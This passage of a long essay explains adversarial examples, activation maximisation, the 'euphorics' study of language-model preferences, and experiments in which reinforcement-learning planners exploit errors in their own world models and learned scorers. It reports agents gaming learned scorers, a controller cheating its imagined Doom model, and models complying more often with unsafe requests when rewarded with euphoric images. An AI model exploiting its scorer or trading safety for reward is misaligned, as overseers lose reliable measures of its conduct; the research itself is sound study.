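An attacker can also start from an ordinary photograph. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes adversarial examples as specially prepared data that look normal to people but that machine-learning models interpret very differently. In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added faint noise to a picture of a panda, which changed a classifier's label from "panda" with 58% confidence to "gibbon" with 99% confidence.

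Their explanation starts with a target whose activation is a weighted sum of pixel values. Suppose each of n weights has size m, and the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. By brightening the pixels with positive weights and darkening those with negative weights, the attacker raises the activation by

ε × m × n

If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the activation would typically move by only ε × m × √n. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, so following the gradient is about 443 times as effective as adding random noise of the same size. Real networks aren't linear, but over small distances they are often close enough for this to work. Such attacks can be a misleading guide to other searches, because a planner that generates options at random would practically never find a change that a gradient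 finds in one step.

Adversarial examples could still be mere holes in what a network has learned, with no connection to the thing it detects. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that they come from real regularities in the data. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they count a feature f, a number the network computes from an image, as useful if it agrees with the label on average:

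E[y × f(x)] > 0

The feature is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst small change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] > 0

A feature that meets only the first condition helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it with a change to the image that people barely notice.

To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, until a classifier assigned it to another class chosen at random. They then gave the image that class as its label. To a person, the images looked mislabelled, such as dogs labelled "cat". Yet a new network trained only on these images classified 63% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they altered and relabelled every image of a given class to the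 same wrong class, so the features that people can see consistently matched the wrong label. The new network still reached 44%. The slight alterations must therefore have contained real information about the classes.

The diamond agent's concept is wrong about glass in a similar way. More training data of the same kind wouldn't correct the error, because sparkle does predict diamond among ordinary stones.

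Adversarial training addresses the problem directly by searching, at each step, for the small change to each image that most increases the network's error, then adjusting the weights to reduce the error on the changed images. This discourages the network from using features that an attacker can easily reverse. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) found that networks trained in this way have maximal images that people can recognise. Plain activation maximisation, without the restrictions that Olah and colleagues had needed, produced clear shapes and textures instead of static. The training method did not guarantee this result, because it had only protected the network against small changes to photographs, and a search that starts from noise makes much larger changes.

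Adversarial training has limits. Even in an adversarially trained network, a recognisable image can activate a concept more strongly than any photograph does, for instance by repeating or exaggerating the concept's distinctive features. The training also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. A standard ResNet-50, a common network, classifies about 76% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, while an adversarially trained version from the same research group manages about 58%. Protection is incomplete even against small changes. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a record 74% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, which ordinary classifiers get almost entirely wrong. People in a small test scored about 90% on attacked images, partly because some attacks had changed the picture so much that it no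 longer clearly showed its original class.

More recent work shows that maximising a concept can produce a recognisable image even when the network isn't robust, if the search is suitably restricted. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025), Fort and Whitaker searched for an image that best matched a caption according to CLIP, a network that compares pictures with text and that had received no adversarial training. They built the image as a sum of layers, from a single pixel up to full resolution, and adjusted all the layers together. This produced natural-looking pictures, whereas the usual method produces adversarial patterns.

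The opposite inference also fails, because a concept that gives sensible results under one search may not under another. In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a classifier that combines predictions from many resolutions. Attacks on it produced changes that looked like the attacker's target class, which seemed good evidence that it processed images as people do. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues then showed that the design had mainly hidden the useful gradients from attackers. Their attacks, adapted to the design, cut its accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images from 62% to no more than 11%.

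### Does the most cat-like image look like a cat?

These experiments became part of an argument about human values. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace questioned whether an AI with a slightly wrong concept of value would be disastrous. People had argued that value is fragile, meaning that leaving out one component could ruin the result. Grace noted that faces seem fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose looks terrible and nobody could list everything that makes a face look right. Yet image generators learn to draw convincing faces from examples.

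The reply was about what happens when something optimises for the learned concept. The image that an ordinary classifier scores as most cat-like usually doesn't look like a cat, as the static and the bus stripes had shown. On this view, a convincing generated face isn't reassuring, because an AI that pursued value would search for the highest-scoring future rather than a typical good one.

Defenders of Grace's point objected that image generators draw samples from a learned distribution of pictures rather than maximising "faceness". A function can describe typical faces well, they argued, even if the input that scores highest on it isn't a face. One participant added that the criticism applies much better to older programs such as DeepDream, which altered pictures to increase a network's activations, than to modern generators.

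Bayes' rule makes the difference between the procedures exact. Let p(x) be the probability of picture x among pictures in general, and let p(cat | x) be a classifier's confidence that x shows a cat. A generator of cats should produce pictures in proportion to

p(x) × p(cat | x)

The first factor, how common a picture is among real pictures, keeps the program from producing static, which almost never occurs among them, however confident the classifier is about it. Activation maximisation drops this factor. Developers can also take an intermediate approach by raising the second factor, the classifier's score, to a power w. With w = 1, the program samples ordinary cats, and as w grows, it comes closer to maximising the classifier's score. Developers often set w above 1 so that pictures fit their descriptions better, but at high settings the pictures become garish and similar to one another.

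Keeping the five best-rated of 10,000 generated faces can make a given picture at most 2,000 times as likely as it was in a single draw from the generator. Static that the generator would produce once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts would still almost never appear. A gradient search has no such limit, so it can fool a classifier that would have ranked the 10,000 faces sensibly.

Maximising p(x) itself may not make the search safe, even though the generator's knowledge of what pictures look like would seem to rule out static. The most probable single outcome can be very unlike a typical one. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, which is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads. Nobody ever sees it, because far more sequences have about 600 heads.

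Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2025) found something similar in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*. A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from noise and removing it step by step. They steered this process towards pictures to which the model assigns a much higher probability density than to its usual output. The results were cartoon-like drawings or blurry images, depending on the settings, even when the training data contained no such pictures. The highest-density pictures have little detail because any particular arrangement of hairs or leaves is one of very many, and so is improbable.

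A cartoon is a milder failure than static, since people can often still tell what it depicts. Even so, a model can generate excellent faces and still assign the highest probability to a poor one. Grace's example is good evidence that networks learn what faces are like, but it is little evidence of what a strong search for the highest score would find. For a planner, the outcome depends on how closely its search resembles sampling. An agent that thinks of a few hundred plausible plans and takes the best is close to the person choosing among generated faces, while one that keeps adjusting a single plan in whatever direction raises its score is closer to the person optimising pixels.

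### Inputs that language models prefer to a cure for cancer

The classifier experiments concern concepts such as "cat", which don't favour one option over another. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Ren, Li and colleagues applied activation maximisation to language models' preferences, which are closer to an agent's values. They optimised inputs so that the models would prefer them to other inputs, and called the results euphorics.

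The target comes from forced choices. The researchers gave a model two options and asked which it preferred. Ren told Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, that this question was the only thing they optimised. To summarise many such choices, the study gives every option a utility with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which allows for inconsistent answers. In this kind of model, the probability of choosing A over B is

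Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If A's mean is two units higher and both standard deviations are one, the model picks A about 92% of the time. An optimiser can then look for an input that wins as many comparisons as possible.

For images, the method is the one Nguyen and colleagues used on classifiers. Gradient descent starts from a 256-by-256-pixel noise image and adjusts the pixels to make the model favour it. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a detailed walk-through of the paper, each run took 500 steps. With the model Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, the image's utility began at about −2, passed that of the best natural image after about 75 steps, and settled near +4.5. The classifier figures lacked this comparison of the optimised input and the real thing on one open-ended scale.

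The finished images still look like coloured noise to people, but the models' descriptions of them included kittens, baby pandas, smiling faces, a woman holding a laughing baby, and a Buddha in a garden with deer and butterflies.

Text is harder to optimise because a word can't change by a tiny amount, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a text generator, with the model's preferences as the reward. One of the resulting texts, for Qwen 2.5 72B, lists warm sunlight through leaves, the smell of fresh bread, a loved one's hand and a cup of tea. *When Will Enough Be Enough?*, a blogger's essay on the study, reports that such scenes appeared when the researchers required the text to describe something that could really happen. Without that requirement, the highest-scoring texts didn't look like anything a person would write. Restricted and unrestricted searches in feature visualisation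 differ in a similar way.

*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports that euphoric images ranked above 97% to 100% of the texts in a joint ranking of 644 text descriptions and 30 images. The texts ranked below them included "cancer is cured" and "world hunger ends". When the researchers reversed the optimisation, the resulting images ranked below 99% of the texts, including one about an asteroid destroying the Earth. The Center for AI Safety reports that models preferred euphoric descriptions of a cosy afternoon to curing cancer and, in some contrived comparisons, chose the euphoric text over saving a human life.

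The images and the texts probably score highly for different reasons. A model that describes pandas in coloured noise, and scores that noise above real photographs of pleasant things, has misjudged what the image shows, so the noise is an ordinary adversarial input. A model that prefers sunlight and fresh bread to a cure for cancer may have read both descriptions correctly but ranked them oddly. The noise is like the cut glass in the diamond example. The preference for sunlight and bread is more like a wrong goal, although a ranking of hypothetical sentences is weak evidence that the model has any goal.

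### What the models did when a choice had consequences

A model gives up nothing by stating a preference between two sentences, so the study included an experiment in which the model had to find the images for itself. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* describes it in detail. In each of 100 rounds, the model picked one of four options that looked alike and then saw an image from that option's pool. The four pools held euphoric images, good natural images, poor natural images, and images optimised to be disliked. The model had to try every option in the first four rounds and chose freely afterwards.

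| Model | Share of choices for the euphoric option | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL 32B | 61% | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 82% | 25% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 78% | 25% |

If a model picked at random in the 96 free rounds, its share of euphoric choices would have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so chance can't explain these results. Language models also tend to repeat patterns from earlier in the text, so a model that has chosen the same option several times may keep choosing it. This could inflate the percentages, but it wouldn't by itself favour the euphoric option over the other three.

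Other effects were smaller. When the researchers offered euphoric images as a reward for complying with unsafe requests, models complied more often than with neutral images, but usually by less than 5 percentage points and rarely by more than 10. Hypothetical rankings, such as one that places an image above a cure for cancer, therefore overstate how much the images can change behaviour.

The optimisation also changed several untargeted measures. Models' ratings of their own happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 on a seven-point scale, and their free writing became more positive. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding barely changed, so the images hadn't simply confused them. The Center for AI Safety takes the joint movement as evidence that the measures reflect one underlying property, but a simpler explanation fits most of the results. If a model sees kittens and laughing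 babies in an image, it will prefer the image, write cheerfully about it and report being happy, whether or not it has a general measure of how well things are going for it. Researchers could test this by giving models their own descriptions of the noise to see whether the words alone scored as highly.

A euphoric image made for one model had little or no effect on another, which suggests that these images depend on peculiarities of the model they were made for. Adversarial examples for classifiers often do transfer between models. Researchers have attributed this to fragile features that different networks learn from the same data.

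In all of these experiments, researchers found the inputs, and the models only chose among the options they were given. The researchers ran the gradient search outside the model, using weights they could read. In the repeated-choice experiment, a model explored four options, one of which contained images that researchers had already optimised. The study therefore shows that such inputs exist for these models and that the models return to them after encountering them. This is a case of an outsider optimising against a model's concept.

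### Preferences, pleasures and roles

Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, asks whether this study and two related ones have found functional valence, meaning states that play the role of pleasure and displeasure whether or not anything feels them. Williams, a philosopher who worked on the paper during a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, accepts that the studies found internal states that vary systematically with what a model reads, but argues that the same results would appear if the models had only preferences or beliefs about what is valuable, or were playing a character who has feelings.

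Some of the doubt comes from how the researchers questioned the models. To measure how a model rated past conversations, they put two transcripts into its context as if it had taken part in them, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". Williams notes that this question presupposes that the model can be happy or sad, and could prompt it to act like somebody who is. The philosopher Jeff Sebo raised a similar doubt, telling Gioino that the system might be representing what a helpful assistant would feel.

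Williams also distinguishes between a scale that summarises choices and a quantity inside the model that produces them. Any sufficiently consistent chooser can be assigned utilities, whether or not those utilities produce its choices. Ren and colleagues offer some evidence of an internal quantity. A probe that computes a weighted sum of the model's activations predicted preferences with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for utilities fitted to the choices. But they didn't alter the activations along the probe's direction to see whether the choices changed.

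According to Williams, Gilg and colleagues have since done this. When they added to a direction that tracks preferences between tasks, Gemma-3-27B chose tasks it would otherwise have turned down. The same intervention had no effect in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. Removing the direction left natural choices almost unchanged, so the direction at most partly determines what the model chooses.

Ren and colleagues gave the models a tool for ending conversations, and the models used it more when the conversation had low utility. Williams considers this closer to a test of valence but points out that the link was much stronger in some models. Models may also end conversations because they judge the topic inappropriate. Williams adds that the study didn't test a corresponding action for getting more of something good. That criticism seems too strong, because a model that keeps returning to the euphoric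 option is taking such an action. But this behaviour still doesn't show whether the model feels pleasure or only prefers the images.

The critique matters less for whether an agent could exploit its own concepts than for the welfare of AI systems, because an image that inflates a preference could mislead a planner as badly as one that inflates a pleasure. The possibility of role-play matters more in practice. If the preferences belong to the assistant character, a different character in the same network might be indifferent to the same image. Williams reports that Gilg and colleagues found that their preference directions varied with the character the model was playing.

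Text that an agent could write for itself can sometimes reproduce an effect first produced by editing a model's activations. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) began with a steering vector for answering in German, the average difference between a model's activations on German and on English text. Adding the vector to the activations makes the model answer in German. Akar then searched for a string to append to the prompt so that the model's activations would match those the vector had produced. For this behaviour, the string reproduced the vector's effect almost perfectly, and it worked on new prompts and on other models. However, answering in German is an easy and familiar behaviour, and a short instruction in plain English would achieve it too.

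### Supernormal stimuli in animals and people

Animals respond to some artificial objects more strongly than to the natural ones, and biologists call these objects supernormal stimuli. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's yellow bill. In experiments that Tinbergen and Perdeck published in 1950, chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with three white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. The rod exaggerated the features that trigger pecking and left out the rest of the gull, much as the striped image left out the rest of the school bus.

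Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) later ran a version of activation maximisation on living monkey brains. They recorded from neurons in a part of the visual system that responds to objects, while an algorithm generated new pictures from those that had made a neuron fire most. The resulting pictures often made the neurons fire more than any natural image tested. Many contained recognisable fragments, such as parts of faces, so they looked more like the images that maximally activate robust networks than like static.

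Human judgements also shift under small changes to an image, though by much less than a classifier's. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two versions of one photograph, each altered to push artificial networks towards a different class, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People picked the version altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 of 255 brightness levels and they could look for as long as they liked. Alterations designed against adversarially trained networks have larger effects. In *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used them to make people report a category the experimenters chose, though the changes were still small compared with the differences between photographs.

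Experimenters made all of these images and objects, but animals sometimes come across a supernormal stimulus that nobody designed to attract them. In Western Australia, the entomologists Gwynne and Rentz (1983) saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny like the females but far larger, and had small bumps near the base that reflected light as a female's wing covers do. The males found the bottles while looking for mates as usual, and stayed on them until the entomologists pulled them off.

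## Do planning agents exploit errors in their own world models and value estimates?

Reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect reward, can come across misleading inputs without anyone supplying them, as the beetles did. They choose actions by comparing learned estimates of future reward, and some also search through a learned world model. If the estimate for an action is too high, the comparison will favour that action. The experiments described here measure how search affects learned estimates. Engineers wrote the search procedure in every system, so the experiments don't test whether an agent that controlled its own planning would search in the same way.

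### Taking the maximum of noisy values

Q-learning is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation, or state, s. The number estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes that action and chooses the best actions afterwards. A discount factor γ, slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less. When the agent takes action a, receives reward R and arrives in state s′, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) a small step towards the target

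R + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. By the optimizer's curse, the highest estimate is too high on average even if the separate estimates are unbiased. As van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) recount in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Thrun and Schwartz calculated the size of this bias in 1993. If m actions are equally good, and their errors are independent and evenly spread between −ε and ε, the target is too high by an average of

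γ × ε × (m − 1)/(m + 1)

This is because the m errors divide the range from −ε to ε into m + 1 gaps with the same average length, 2ε/(m + 1). The largest error is one gap below ε, so on average it equals ε(m − 1)/(m + 1).

Suppose the diamond agent stands at a junction of ten tunnels, none of which contains any diamond. Its estimates are off by up to 1 kilogram either way, and γ is 0.99. The highest estimate averages 9/11 of a kilogram, or about 0.82, so after discounting, the target is 0.81 kilograms too high. If every tunnel leads to another junction of ten empty tunnels, the estimates at each junction include the bias from the next one plus their own errors. The bias b settles where b = 0.99 × (b + 0.82), at about 81 kilograms, although each estimate adds an error of at most 1 kilogram.

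Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that, in practice, the errors differ between states and actions and the updates spread them to other estimates, so the agent learns the wrong relative values.

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, trains two sets of estimates on different experiences. One set chooses the action and the other supplies its value:

R + γ × Q₂(s′, the action with the highest Q₁)

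In the mine, the agent still uses Q₁ to pick a tunnel, and Q₁ overestimates that tunnel's value. But Q₂'s error about the tunnel is as likely to be negative as positive, so the upward bias disappears. If the tunnels differ in value, the target becomes slightly too low on average, because the tunnel picked using Q₁ sometimes isn't the best. In Q-learning, current estimates affect later choices, so more accurate estimates can also lead to better actions.

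Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this on DQN, a deep network from Google DeepMind that learned to play Atari games from the screen. They compared its value estimates with the discounted reward the trained agent then collected. The estimates were too high in all 49 games, by varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell as the estimates grew enormously during training. Each search is small, since an Atari joystick allows at most 18 actions, but the algorithm repeats it millions of times and learns from the results, which inflates the agent's own value estimates.

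Their alternative, Double DQN, lets the current network choose the action and an older copy of the same network evaluate it. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median score rose from 93.5% with DQN to 114.7% with Double DQN. When games began from positions that a human player had reached, it rose from 47.5% to 88.4%. The score rose from 70% to 180% in Asterix but fell from 63% to 21% in Centipede. DQN played Pong optimally even though it slightly overestimated how well it would do.

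An older copy of the network shares many errors with the current one, so the two aren't independent. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) trains two value functions that learn from each other, as in the original proposal. This method reduces overestimation more than Double DQN does and outperforms it in aggregate on 57 Atari games.

The problem grows when several agents choose their actions jointly. Ten agents with ten actions each have 10¹⁰ combinations to compare. *QSIM* (2026) derives an upper limit on the bias for normally distributed errors, and this limit grows with the square root of the number of agents.

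### A controller that learned to cheat its model

The best-known example of an agent exploiting a world model comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), in which an agent learned to play a scenario from the shooting game Doom inside the model before it saw the real game. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the player survives by dodging them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

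The researchers first recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network, which has a memory of earlier frames, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. These predictions form an imitation of the game that responds to the player's moves. An evolutionary algorithm then tested many versions of a small controller with 1,088 adjustable numbers in this imitation, and kept modifying the ones that survived longest. Finally, the researchers put the resulting controller into the real game.

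In early experiments, the controller found movements that stopped the imagined monsters from firing at all in some episodes. When a fireball started to form, the controller moved in a way that made the fireball vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller was unusually well placed to find the model's weaknesses because it received the predicting network's internal memory as well as the imagined frames.

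The predicting network outputs a range of possible next frames and draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real episodes:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
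| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. Added randomness makes the model harder to exploit, but too much of it leaves the controller little to learn from. At a randomness setting of 1.15, the model was harder to play than the real game, and the controller scored higher in the real game than in training.

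The top row is only partly a case of exploitation. At a temperature of 0.10, the model always continues with its most likely prediction, so the imagined monsters never fire, whatever the player does. Nearly any controller would get a perfect score without searching for a flaw. The vanishing fireballs are clearer evidence of exploitation, since the controller had to move in particular ways to produce them.

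The evolutionary algorithm did the searching and exploited errors in the learned model. The finished controller reacts to each frame with moves that earned reward in the model during training, without imagining or comparing plans, so this is an amortised version of the problem.

### Why longer planning finds the model's errors

Other agents search while they act. In model predictive control, an agent plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first few, observes the result and plans again. Its world model is trained to predict recorded experience, but the planner uses it to evaluate action sequences that may look nothing like that experience. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that the model's average error on its training data does not limit the gap between the predicted and true costs of the plans a planner considers.

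A planner that follows gradients moves directly towards such gaps. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines a plan's predicted cost as its true cost minus the model's optimism about it, so the direction that lowers the predicted cost fastest is the sum of one that lowers the true cost and one that raises the optimism. Once the easy real improvements run out, most of the planner's movement can come from raising the optimism.

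Liu and colleagues measured this with a simulated four-legged robot that walks through a maze towards a place shown in an image. The planner adjusts its actions in up to 90 gradient steps. At 720 points along the robot's routes, they stopped the search after different numbers of steps, ran each plan in the simulator from the same state, and measured the real error, which is the distance between the result and the current subgoal. The first ten steps reduced the real error from 25.3 to 23.0. It was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling, and the gap between predicted and real error grew from 8.6 to 16.7. The extra steps were mostly wasted, but they did little harm to the plans.

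They then compared eight candidate plans from each of three sources, at 300 points:

| Source of the plans | Correlation between predicted and real ranking | Average optimism | Real error of the plan the model chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 17.4 | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions from similar situations | 0.41 | 1.9 | 30.1 |
| A network trained to propose plans for a goal | 0.28 | 1.2 | 23.0 |

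The same model could rank ordinary plans but not plans the planner had optimised against it. The lack of correlation alone would be weak evidence of exploitation, since strong selection shrinks correlations even when it does no harm. The jump in optimism, from under 2 to 17.4, is harder to explain without exploitation. The planner's search exploited errors in the agent's own world model, much as in the experiments by Tian and colleagues.

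### When the scorer is wrong and the model is right

These planners' predictions were wrong, like those of the diamond agent that chose the overpressured reactor. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied the equivalent of the cut glass. Their planner used the true simulator, so its predictions were perfect, but it judged plans with a scorer trained on people's or a simulated teacher's preferences between pairs of short clips.

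At each step, the planner takes a plan from a policy that imitates successful behaviour and generates 256 random variations of it. It averages the variations, weighting each by exp(score/λ), and carries out the first action of the average. A small λ puts nearly all the weight on the top-scoring plans. The table shows true returns for gentle search (λ = 3) and hard search (λ = 0.01).

| Task and labels | Imitation policy alone | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with a perfect scorer |
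|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopping, crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 simulated labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 simulated labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

With human labels, hard search never opened the drawer in 20 runs, although the imitation policy opened it every time. In recorded runs, the robot arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle. With simulated labels, the arm moved to a corner of the workspace that the scorer rated highly but the arm had never visited in the data.

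The hopping robot also did badly because its planner looked only 20 steps ahead and missed the fall. Even with a perfect scorer, harder search made it fall more often. Search with a learned scorer can still help. On a window-opening task, it raised the true return from 295 to at least 375.

The scorer trained on human labels had the best accuracy on clips held back from training, at 97%. But the person could not choose between the clips in 55 of the 300 pairs, and a planner that compares small variations needs to get such close calls right. When Bakshi and Bose instead ordered the clips in every pair by their true returns, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. In the version with 500 simulated labels, the scorer ranked 88% of held-back pairs correctly, yet its scores had only a 0.07 correlation with the true returns of the plans the planner was considering. Testing either scorer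 on ordinary examples would not have revealed the problem.

The finding also holds when the agent has to learn its world model. With learned predictions and a perfect scorer, hard search improved the drawer result to 1,013. When the scorer was also learned, moving from gentle to hard search reduced the result from 842 to 650. So the planner exploits the learned scorer even when the learned predictions are good enough to find better plans. This is the closest measured equivalent to an agent exploiting its own concept, although the researchers trained the scorer separately and connected it to the planner themselves.

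### How large is the gap in current planners?

Many current planners look only a few steps ahead and use a learned value function to estimate the rewards after that. TD-MPC2, one of the strongest, plans three steps ahead. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the discounted returns its learned policy earned over 100 episodes. The estimates were 15% too high for a one-legged robot standing up and 231% too high for a trotting dog. For a humanoid robot with 61 controls, they were 746% too high on a sliding task and 2,159% too high on a running task.

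Lin and colleagues blame a mismatch between the planner, which chooses the agent's actions, and a fast learned policy, whose next actions the value function learns to evaluate. If the value function overrates one of those actions, the planner may never try it, so the error goes uncorrected. An ordinary Q-learning agent would try the action, receive less reward than estimated and lower its estimate.

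Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q, an agent that normally acts without searching. The two agents had similarly accurate models. The planner improved TD-MPC2's scores on 12 of 17 tasks but lowered MR.Q's on 16 of the same tasks. It also made MR.Q's value estimates too high on nearly every task, and the only task where it raised MR.Q's score was the one with the least overestimation.

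They then trained ten value functions and used the lowest of the ten estimates, both in training and in planning. On the Gym collection of simulated robots, MR.Q scored 1.46 without search, 0.67 with search, and 1.54 with search and this correction. On humanoid tasks that involve hands, the scores were 0.31, 0.38 and 0.58. In a third collection, search with the correction still did slightly worse than no search. With two value functions instead of ten, the corrected agent's Gym score fell by 0.63, which suggests that overestimation had caused most of the drop in score when search was added there.

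Other papers report much smaller gaps. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual returns for a gradient-based planner that swings up a two-part pendulum. It attributes this to short plans and replanning at every step, but it measured the difference only on that task. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners on a robot navigation task. Their predicted returns were 2.05 to 2.19 points too high with 10-step plans and 2.41 to 2.56 points too high with 30-step plans. The paper attributes the optimism to a value function deliberately fitted to better-than-average outcomes. It found no evidence that combining gradients with sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone did.

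The gap therefore ranges from almost nothing to more than twenty times the true return. Some of the gap exists before any search. In *Events, Not Pixels*, Liu and Tang (2026) tested published world models of Atari games on recorded actions, which nobody had chosen by their predicted score. A separate network that reads rewards from the frames gave one model's imagined Boxing rollouts an average return of 6.67, while the real average was 2.31.

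To find the source of such errors, Liu and Tang replaced selected steps of an imagined game with real ones. Replacing the few steps around a reward or the end of a game removed a median of 70% of the error in the return, compared with 17% for the same number of random steps. The imagined frames at these moments looked as accurate as the rest, but most of the models had left out real events. When a model leaves out a point that the player would score, a good plan looks worse, so search overlooks it rather than exploiting an inflated score. Restoring the events made the models better at picking the best of eight plans.

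### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

Errors in a world model build up as the agent predicts further ahead. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one behaviour above another that does better in the real environment. It proves that every imperfect model is exploitable if the agent can choose from a large enough range of behaviours, except in special cases such as a model whose errors never change any ranking. The result is limited because the two behaviours may differ only trivially and a real search may never compare them.

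The paper's second result deals with disagreements that are large enough to matter. Suppose that rewards at each step lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest difference between the model's probabilities for the next state and the true ones, measured by total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. The model and the environment cannot disagree about two behaviours by more than ε in each direction as long as the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

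H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires δ = 0.0001, so a model must be a hundred times as accurate to plan about ten times as far. This is a worst-case guarantee, and many agents can plan further without trouble.

Deeper search can also perform worse even when there are no errors to exploit. Chang and colleagues describe a corridor in which one of ten actions leads forward and the other nine end the attempt. A planner with a perfect model that tries 1,000 random sequences has a 63% chance of finding the way through three steps, but only about a one in ten million chance for ten steps. Poor results from deeper search are therefore not enough to show exploitation, and experimenters also need to compare the predicted return with the real one.

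MuZero, a Google DeepMind agent, learns its own model of games such as chess and Go and uses it to search ahead before each move. When *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) removed or changed parts of MuZero, search helped most during training, by providing better moves for the policy to imitate and more informative games to learn from. In most environments, simple and shallow planning did as well as more complex planning. Extra search after training helped only slightly in unfamiliar situations, and only if the model was very accurate. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) cites later experiments in which looking further ahead brought diminishing gains even with perfect predictions, so model error can't be the only limit on planning.

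*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that MuZero's model predicts poorly when it has to evaluate policies unlike those that generated its training data. This limits how much planning can improve on what the agent already does. However, MuZero's learned policy tends to steer the search towards moves that the model predicts well. This protects the agent from some of the model's errors, though MuZero's engineers decided how much influence the policy has.

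### Limiting the search

Other planners also rely on learned suggestions. Liu and colleagues used a network to generate 100 plans for the robot in the maze and the world model to choose one. With no gradient steps, the real error was 20.2, lower than after any amount of gradient search they tested. *Back on Track* (2026) samples plans close to the action that a learned policy recommends, and reports that this reduces exploitation of the world model but doesn't eliminate it.

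A result by Bakshi and Bose helps to explain why limited selection is safer. Suppose that a scorer's errors on N candidate plans have a standard deviation of σ. If the planner takes the single best-scoring plan, its real gain over an average plan can fall short of the predicted gain by as much as

σ × √(N − 1)

For 256 plans, the largest possible shortfall is about 16σ. It drops to 1.7σ if the planner instead picks uniformly at random from the 64 best plans.

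Developers also use ensembles, several networks trained for the same job. The networks often disagree about unfamiliar plans, so a planner can avoid plans they disagree on or use only the lowest estimate, as in the correction to MR.Q. This works only when the networks make different mistakes. In the drawer task with simulated labels, subtracting the disagreement among five scorers raised the result of hard search from 504 to 801. With human labels, the same method opened the drawer in only one of ten runs. Bakshi and Bose found that disagreement could understate the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8, because scorers trained on the same labels share mistakes.

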